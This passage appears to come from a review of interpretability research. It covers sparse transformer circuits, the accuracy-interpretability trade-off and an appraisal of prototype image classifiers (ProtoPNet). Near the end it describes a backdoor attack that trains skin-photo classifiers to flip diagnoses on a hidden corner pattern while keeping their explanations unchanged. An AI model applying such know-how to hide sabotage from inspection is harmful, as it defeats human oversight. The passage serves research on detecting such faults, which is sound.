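The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to about 85%, but people's scores varied much less. With real photos as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and their scores were unrelated to the network's accuracy. With synthetic images, people did worse overall, and their scores tended to be lower for more accurate networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The researchers also compared the networks by how closely their decisions resembled people's, and found that those with a closer resemblance were no easier to interpret.

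A score of 80% can overstate how well people understood these units, because the new photos were the ones that activated the unit most and least out of the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photos, people's scores dropped sharply with real examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned to recognise the extremes of a unit's behaviour but knew much less about the rest of it.

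Nine networks are too few to rule out a modest relation between accuracy and interpretability, especially since they differ in several ways at once. The test also assumes that single units are the right parts to study. If a network spreads a concept over many units, people could fail the test on each unit even though the concept is easy to understand. The results don't apply to newer methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which are used to find these combinations of units. On the other hand, an equal average score per unit may make the larger networks seem more interpretable than they are, because anyone trying to understand a whole network would have more units to learn.

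### Language models with mostly zero weights

If improving accuracy doesn't make a model more interpretable, researchers can try to train for both. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the model. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

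They measured interpretability by the size of the model's circuits. A circuit is a part of the model that can do a particular task by itself. For each of 20 tasks, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task while every other node was frozen at its average value. The score was the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double, and its circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections.

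Gao and colleagues plotted this score against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in general. Each point on the chart is one model, and points nearer the lower left are better on both measures. These three invented models show how to read it:

| Model | Loss | Connections in the average circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 400 |
| B | 1.40 | 100 |
| C | 1.30 | 100 |

Between A and B there is a trade-off, because B has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. C has a better design, which predicts as well as A with circuits as small as B's, so the trade-off was limited to the models available at the time. A fair comparison of two designs holds one measure equal and compares the other. At equal loss, Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one.

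How the two measures moved together depended on what the researchers changed:

| Change | Prediction of text | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| More zeros in a model of the same size | Worse | Smaller |
| A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| Longer training | Better | Generally larger |

A lower loss therefore doesn't indicate circuit size unless the paper also explains where the improvement came from. The chart also doesn't account for computation. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of similar capability, so they would compare much less favorably at equal computation. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way to avoid this inefficiency.

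Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. One circuit computes whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects open brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did so, as did dense models of similar capability. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit, although the researchers had picked the three tasks because they looked simple.

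### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit is useful only if it shows how the whole model does the task. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. As a control, Drori then compared a real task with a nonsense version. The real task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit for the nonsense version that was right more than 95% of the time, though it used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

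In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many circuits did this, and they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

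Drori blames the search method and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a mistake. The criticism also may not fully apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set unused nodes to zero instead of their average values. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that it had made them less faithful.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits and examined single weights. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To pass, a rule had to meet three conditions on new text:

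- Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage.
- Restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%.
- The rule could apply to no more than half of the text.

In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had reliable descriptions, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes the parts of a model easier to describe, though most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable description. The study didn't match the models by how well they predict text, so it can't show how much performance is lost in making them easier to describe.

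Removing weights after training seems to work less well. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and then trained it further to recover accuracy. At 70%, accuracy ended within a few points of the original, and at 90% it was about 20 points lower. Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about one class, such as alligators. In the original model, this set contained 15% of the nodes, or about 11,000. In the pruned models it was slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, even when accuracy had fallen by about 20 points.

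The pruned circuits did look three to nine times smaller when measured by number of weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. This could also explain part of the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found, since they count connections too, and their sparse models have far fewer connections per neuron. Zhang also trained the original model further without pruning it, and this alone made its circuits slightly larger. Without that control, a reader might attribute the whole change to pruning.

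### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Many researchers believe that a model people can understand must be less accurate. A simple argument seems to support them. Let F be a large class of models and S the simple ones within it. If L(F) and L(S) are the lowest errors that any model in each class can achieve, then

L(S) ≥ L(F),

because every model in S is also in F. Requiring a simple model can therefore never improve on the best possible error. But the two errors may be equal, so the argument doesn't show that simplicity costs anything. It also concerns the best possible models, which researchers with limited data can't identify. In practice, a simple model may do better on new data because it has less freedom to fit accidents in the training data.

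Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that choosing an interpretable model often sacrifices little or no accuracy. For most problems where the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, Rudin expects many different models to be about equally accurate, and a large enough set of such models probably includes a simple one. One simple model predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or have more than three earlier offences. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose workings are secret.

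Rudin also points out that people who can read a model can find and fix mistakes in its data, so interpretability may lead to better accuracy. But finding a simple model can take a lot of computation and knowledge of the subject.

The evidence from tabular data mostly supports Rudin's view. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, for instance, the additive model was easier to read than SHAP's plots of a model with about the same accuracy. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (Liu and Udell, 2020) used 25 tabular datasets to test how consistently different methods rank the most important inputs. When models were highly accurate, the coefficients of logistic regression, the simplest model tested, gave the most consistent rankings overall.

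Liu and Udell also found that rankings became more consistent as accuracy rose, but this doesn't establish that accuracy improves interpretability. They varied accuracy by changing the amount of training data, which could explain both results, since a model with little data will be less accurate and its rankings will change more from one sample to the next. A method can also give the same wrong ranking every time, and the study didn't test whether anyone understood the rankings.

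The loss of accuracy is easier to see in models for text. Serrano and Smith's models without an encoder had more informative attention weights but were less accurate. Leaving out the encoder is only one way to make a model readable, and another design might lose less accuracy.

Images are harder still, because a single pixel means nothing and a short rule about pixels would be useless. A concept bottleneck can lose a lot of accuracy if its list of concepts is incomplete. Rudin's answer for images is a network that compares parts of a new photo with parts of its training photos. Its designers reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks, so it avoids the trade-off only if people can understand its comparisons.

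## A complete appraisal: image classifiers that compare with prototypes

For images, Rudin recommends the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-authored, introduced it. ProtoPNet explains a prediction with pairs of pictures, one from the new photo and one from a training photo. Other researchers have since tested ProtoPNets and their successors in many of the ways described so far.

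### How a ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen and colleagues worked mainly with CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species. Their network classifies a photo in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photo into a grid of 7×7 cells, each with a list of 128 to 512 numbers.
2. The ProtoPNet compares every cell with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as a cell's. If d is the distance between the two lists, their similarity is log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)], where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite.
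3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. It multiplies these similarities by fitted weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

In one example, a photo of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 to one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

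People can't read a list of 128 numbers, so a training step ties each prototype to a picture by replacing it with the nearest cell from any training photo of the same species. To display the prototype, a program enlarges the 7×7 map of similarities to the size of that photo and draws a box around the highest 5% of values.

### The claims at first publication

| Claim | What Chen and colleagues offered | Compared with |
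|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNets are about as accurate as ordinary networks | Test accuracy over three runs | Six ordinary networks |
| The explanation is part of the calculation | The design itself | Post-hoc methods |
| Matched patches show the same part of a bird | Example pictures | Nothing |
| ProtoPNets are more interpretable than other deep models | The kind of explanation each model gives, with no test on people | Models that highlight parts of the image |

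The accuracy claim mostly holds. ProtoPNets beat the ordinary networks by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points on two older network designs and lost by 0.3 to 3.5 points on the other four. But *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that the original code used accuracy on the test photos to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate the reported accuracy. Several later projects copied this code.

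Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%. Chen and colleagues say the combined model keeps "the same interpretable form", because it is still a sum of similarities. But each network has ten prototypes per species, so a reader now has 30 comparisons to check for every species instead of ten.

The second claim is true by construction, since the displayed similarities add up to the score. Chen and colleagues did not measure the interpretability of individual prototypes, partly because the existing dataset of labeled visual concepts didn't suit bird species. To support the claim that matched patches show the same part, such as a head or a yellow wing stripe, they give selected examples and state that this is generally true.

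### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

ProtoPNets weren't generally more accurate than ordinary networks, so there is no overall gain to explain with a placebo control. Such a control can still test whether their accuracy depends on prototypes that make sense to people. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) ran such a test on ProtoViT, a newer and more accurate prototype network. They trained bird classifiers as usual, replaced each prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photos, and retrained the final weights.

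| Image network inside ProtoViT | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

One of these networks correctly identified a bird, the least auklet, mainly because its eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Few people would accept that as an explanation, yet the best of these networks lost only 1.5 points of accuracy.

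This placebo removes the meaning of the pictures but keeps much of the numerical information, because Baniecki and Biecek chose car patches that were close to the original prototypes. When they used a simpler way of choosing car patches, accuracy fell to between 69% and 77%. So the network needs suitable prototypes, but they don't have to make sense to a person. The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the bird pictures in an ordinary ProtoViT aren't misleading, though it doesn't show that they are.

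*What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) reports a similar result for a related method that improves an object classifier by adding class prototypes made from scans. Replacing the prototypes with random ones, or shuffling the real ones between classes, changed the improvement by no more than half a point.

### Small changes to the photo

A randomisation check is less likely to reveal a problem in a ProtoPNet than in a saliency method, because the class score is calculated from the similarities, which can't stay fixed while the score changes. It is less clear whether a high similarity means what the paired pictures suggest. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that a ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it assigns two patches a high similarity exactly when they look similar to a person, and they tested both directions of this condition.

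In one experiment, they changed each pixel in parts of a photo by at most 3% of the brightness range, too little for people to see. They chose the changes to make a prototype of a bird's head match somewhere else, such as the stomach. The network still named the right species in their examples. On 200 photos, they moved at least one of the five strongest matches 99.5% of the time with one network and 93% with another.

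These rates overstate how easily any given match moves, since each photo allowed five attempts. If the attempts were independent, success rates of 65% and 41% per match would produce them. The displayed similarity was also faithful, because the network did compute a high value for the stomach, but the reader's assumption about why the value was high was wrong.

Training the networks to resist such noise reduced the rates to 34% and 27% but also lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Someone choosing between the versions by accuracy would pick the one whose matches are easier to move with noise.

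In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photos of 100 randomly chosen species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen without a deliberate attack if a dataset came from two sources. The compression leaves traces that people hardly notice.

| Image network | Trained and tested on normal photos | Trained and tested with half the species compressed | The compressed-data network, tested on normal photos |
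|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

These ProtoPNets were three to five points more accurate than the originals, probably because they could use the compression traces to rule out half of the species. Their explanations still showed matching bird parts and gave no sign that compression mattered. Compressing random training photos from every species mostly fixed the problem. Networks trained this way were at most two points less accurate on normal photos than those trained without compression.

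Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as "a call for caution" and don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), an early response to this kind of problem, adds information about which visual characteristics made a patch and a prototype count as similar. That information comes from a post-hoc method, so it needs its own test of faithfulness.

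### Whether the box marks the right place

On a photo 224 pixels wide, each cell of the grid corresponds to a 32×32-pixel square. But the numbers for that cell also depend on pixels well outside the square, because each layer of the image network combines information from neighbouring positions. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a displayed patch may therefore depend on context outside its box. It recommends image networks with strictly local features, and tests that remove the matched region and measure the effect.

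Few researchers run such tests. Le and colleagues closely examined 101 papers on medical images. Twenty-six gave explicit explanations based on parts or similar cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

Some prototypes are unhelpful even when the boxes are right. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) examined a ProtoPNet in which five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck, and two of those for the red-breasted merganser showed background. When the researchers rotated a test photo by 25 degrees, one of the closest prototypes was a piece of background from a photo of another species.

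*Diverse by Design* (2026) presents a network built to avoid such repetition. It reports 81.69% accuracy on the bird photos and automatic scores of 0.596 for coverage and 0.427 for diversity. Readers could learn more from more varied prototypes, but neither score tests this with readers. The network could still match new photos to varied prototypes for reasons that nobody can see.

### What people can do with the comparisons

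Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran the first study of ProtoPNets with people. HIVE is a set of tasks for comparing kinds of visual explanation. 950 people took part online, 50 for each combination of method and task. They judged bird photos without seeing the species names, so that they would have to use the explanations.

In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct species, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM heatmaps for an ordinary network.

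| | ProtoPNet | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 73.2% | 72.4% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 53.6% | 67.2% |
| Correct species picked from four, when the model was right | 54.5% | 71.2% |

With ProtoPNet, people were somewhat better at rejecting wrong predictions, but they still believed more than half of them. If right and wrong predictions were equally common, people would judge 59.8% correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The distinction task also works as a rough simulatability test, because the right species was always the one the model predicted. On this task, people did much better than chance with ProtoPNet, but worse than with the post-hoc heatmaps. The interpretable design therefore had no consistent advantage. The two methods explained different networks and had different displays, so the comparison can't isolate the effect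 of the design.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches looked. They found no significant relation between these ratings and ProtoPNet's similarities, and concluded that the model's measure of similarity differs from people's, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and a negative value seems to indicate agreement here, probably because the model's closest match has rank 1. The reported p-values are consistent with a calculation on only ten points, so the test could have missed even a moderate relation. The result is clearer for ProtoTree, a related design, whose similarities had a correlation of 0.06 with people's ratings.

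Participants nevertheless valued explanations, so someone who measured only preference would have reported a success. On average, participants said they would use a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks for fine-grained ratings, which people give unreliably. It also objects that HIVE departs from the model's own procedure by hiding the similarity values and splitting the prototypes by class. The objection to the ratings is reasonable. But if people had seen all the values and weights, they could have found the model's answer by adding up numbers, without looking at the pictures. Hiding the values tests whether the pictures explain anything. A better study would include one version with the values and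 one without.

*DisParQ* (2026) uses a narrower test. It showed 120 people examples of one prototype and a new photo with four marked regions, and asked which region the model had matched to the prototype. This simulatability test for a single prototype could show whether people understand what the prototype responds to, but not whether they could predict the species or notice a mistake.

### Do prototypes make errors easier to find?

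Defenders of the design can accept most of these results and still prefer it. Even if laypeople often believe wrong predictions, a developer who sees that a prototype shows a text marker on an X-ray knows what to fix. Le and colleagues describe two such fixes. Users of PIP-Net, a later prototype network, can remove a suspicious prototype from the calculation by setting its weight to zero. IAIA-BL, a network for mammograms, penalizes prototypes during training if they respond to healthy tissue, based on regions marked by experts.

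This is an advantage over an ordinary saliency map, which has no part that someone can switch off. There is also some evidence from users in another setting. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of a program that drives a simulated racing car, in which only one of two groups of 25 people saw prototypical situations as explanations. The study reports that the prototypes helped people anticipate the program's failures but didn't make them more confident overall. An image classifier would also need this comparison with no explanation.

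The advantage is limited to errors that appear in one part of an image. A text marker in a scan can become a prototype because it occupies one place. JPEG compression leaves traces across the whole photo, and no patch displayed in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment revealed them.

Baniecki and Biecek found a similar limit when they deliberately sabotaged PIP-Nets, training them to change their diagnosis of skin photos whenever a small pattern appeared in a corner. After a simple version of this attack, a prototype highlighted the pattern, so someone inspecting the explanations could have caught it. They then trained the networks to keep their explanations nearly the same with and without the pattern. One such network still changed its prediction on 91% of the photos with the pattern, and its accuracy on normal photos was 87.5%, compared with 87.6% before the attack. The attack requires control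 over training, so we can learn little from it about accidental errors. But neither a reassuring explanation nor an unchanged accuracy score can rule out sabotage.

Prototype networks are therefore well supported as tools for developers who want to find and remove localized faults, but the case that users understand the networks' individual predictions is much weaker.

### The shortcuts and their checks

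The table collects the mistaken inferences from the earlier sections, in wording typical of papers, and marks which of them matter for prototype networks.

| How it reads in a paper | What catches it | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|---|
| "More accurate and more interpretable", with one table of scores | A separate measurement and comparison for each claim | Yes, with "as accurate" in place of "more accurate" |
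| "Interpretable by design", or a citation that says so | A test with people, on a model of the same size | Yes |
| "The readable part improved accuracy, so the model uses its meaning" | A placebo control | Partly: there was no general gain, but car prototypes kept most of the accuracy |
| "The heatmap highlights the right object" | Randomised weights, and evidence of faithfulness before any comparison with experts | Yes, for the boxes |
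| "These values are part of the calculation, so they explain the output" | Changing or removing what the explanation marks | Yes |
| "Writing out its reasoning helps the model, so the text reports its reasons" | Filler text and planted hints | No, but the JPEG traces worked like a planted hint |
| "People predict this model's outputs better" | Balanced test items and a group without explanations | Not claimed |
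| "Users trust it", or "users decide better with it" | A group that sees only the recommendation, and a count of errors caught | Yes, if authors cite people's preferences |
| "Our interpretability score improved" | Random baselines and a comparison with people's results | Yes, for coverage and diversity |
| "The method works on a practical task, so our account of the model is right" | Simple baselines and a placebo version | Not claimed |
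| "We gave up some accuracy for interpretability" | Measuring both | Yes |

Two checklists from 2026 cover some of the same ground. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask five questions about an explainability paper: whether it defines its goal precisely, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness, names a concrete use, and evaluates the method with people in that setting. They list "visualization as validation" as a common fault, which describes much of the original evidence for ProtoPNets. Rudin co-wrote both papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues aim their checklist at post-hoc methods and prefer interpretable models where those are feasible, but the questions suit both.

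Their checklist improves on the table by requiring a definition and a use. Without these, a reader can't tell which test with people would be relevant. But none of the five questions is about what caused an accuracy gain, so a paper could satisfy all of them and still attribute a gain to its readable part when random words would also have produced it.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, offer a ten-item checklist for papers that divide a prediction among its inputs, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. They want authors to state the choices behind the numbers, such as what it means for an input to be absent and what the input is compared with. These details let others recompute an explanation and see which assumptions it depends on. The table doesn't cover this. But reporting an assumption doesn't test it. Sarpong and Commey also leave out interpretable models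 and explanations by example, so their checklist doesn't apply directly to ProtoPNets. For prototypes, a similar item would have authors report how they drew the boxes and how much of the photo can influence each cell.

A paper can avoid many of these problems by claiming only what it tested. Chen and colleagues wrote that ProtoPNet provides "a level of interpretability that is absent in other interpretable deep models". Given their evidence, they could have written: "For each prediction, ProtoPNet shows the training patches it compared with the photo and how much each comparison added to the score. We have not tested whether this helps people predict its answers or notice its mistakes." Since the HIVE study, an author could replace the last sentence with: "In one study, people who saw these comparisons still believed 54% of its wrong predictions."
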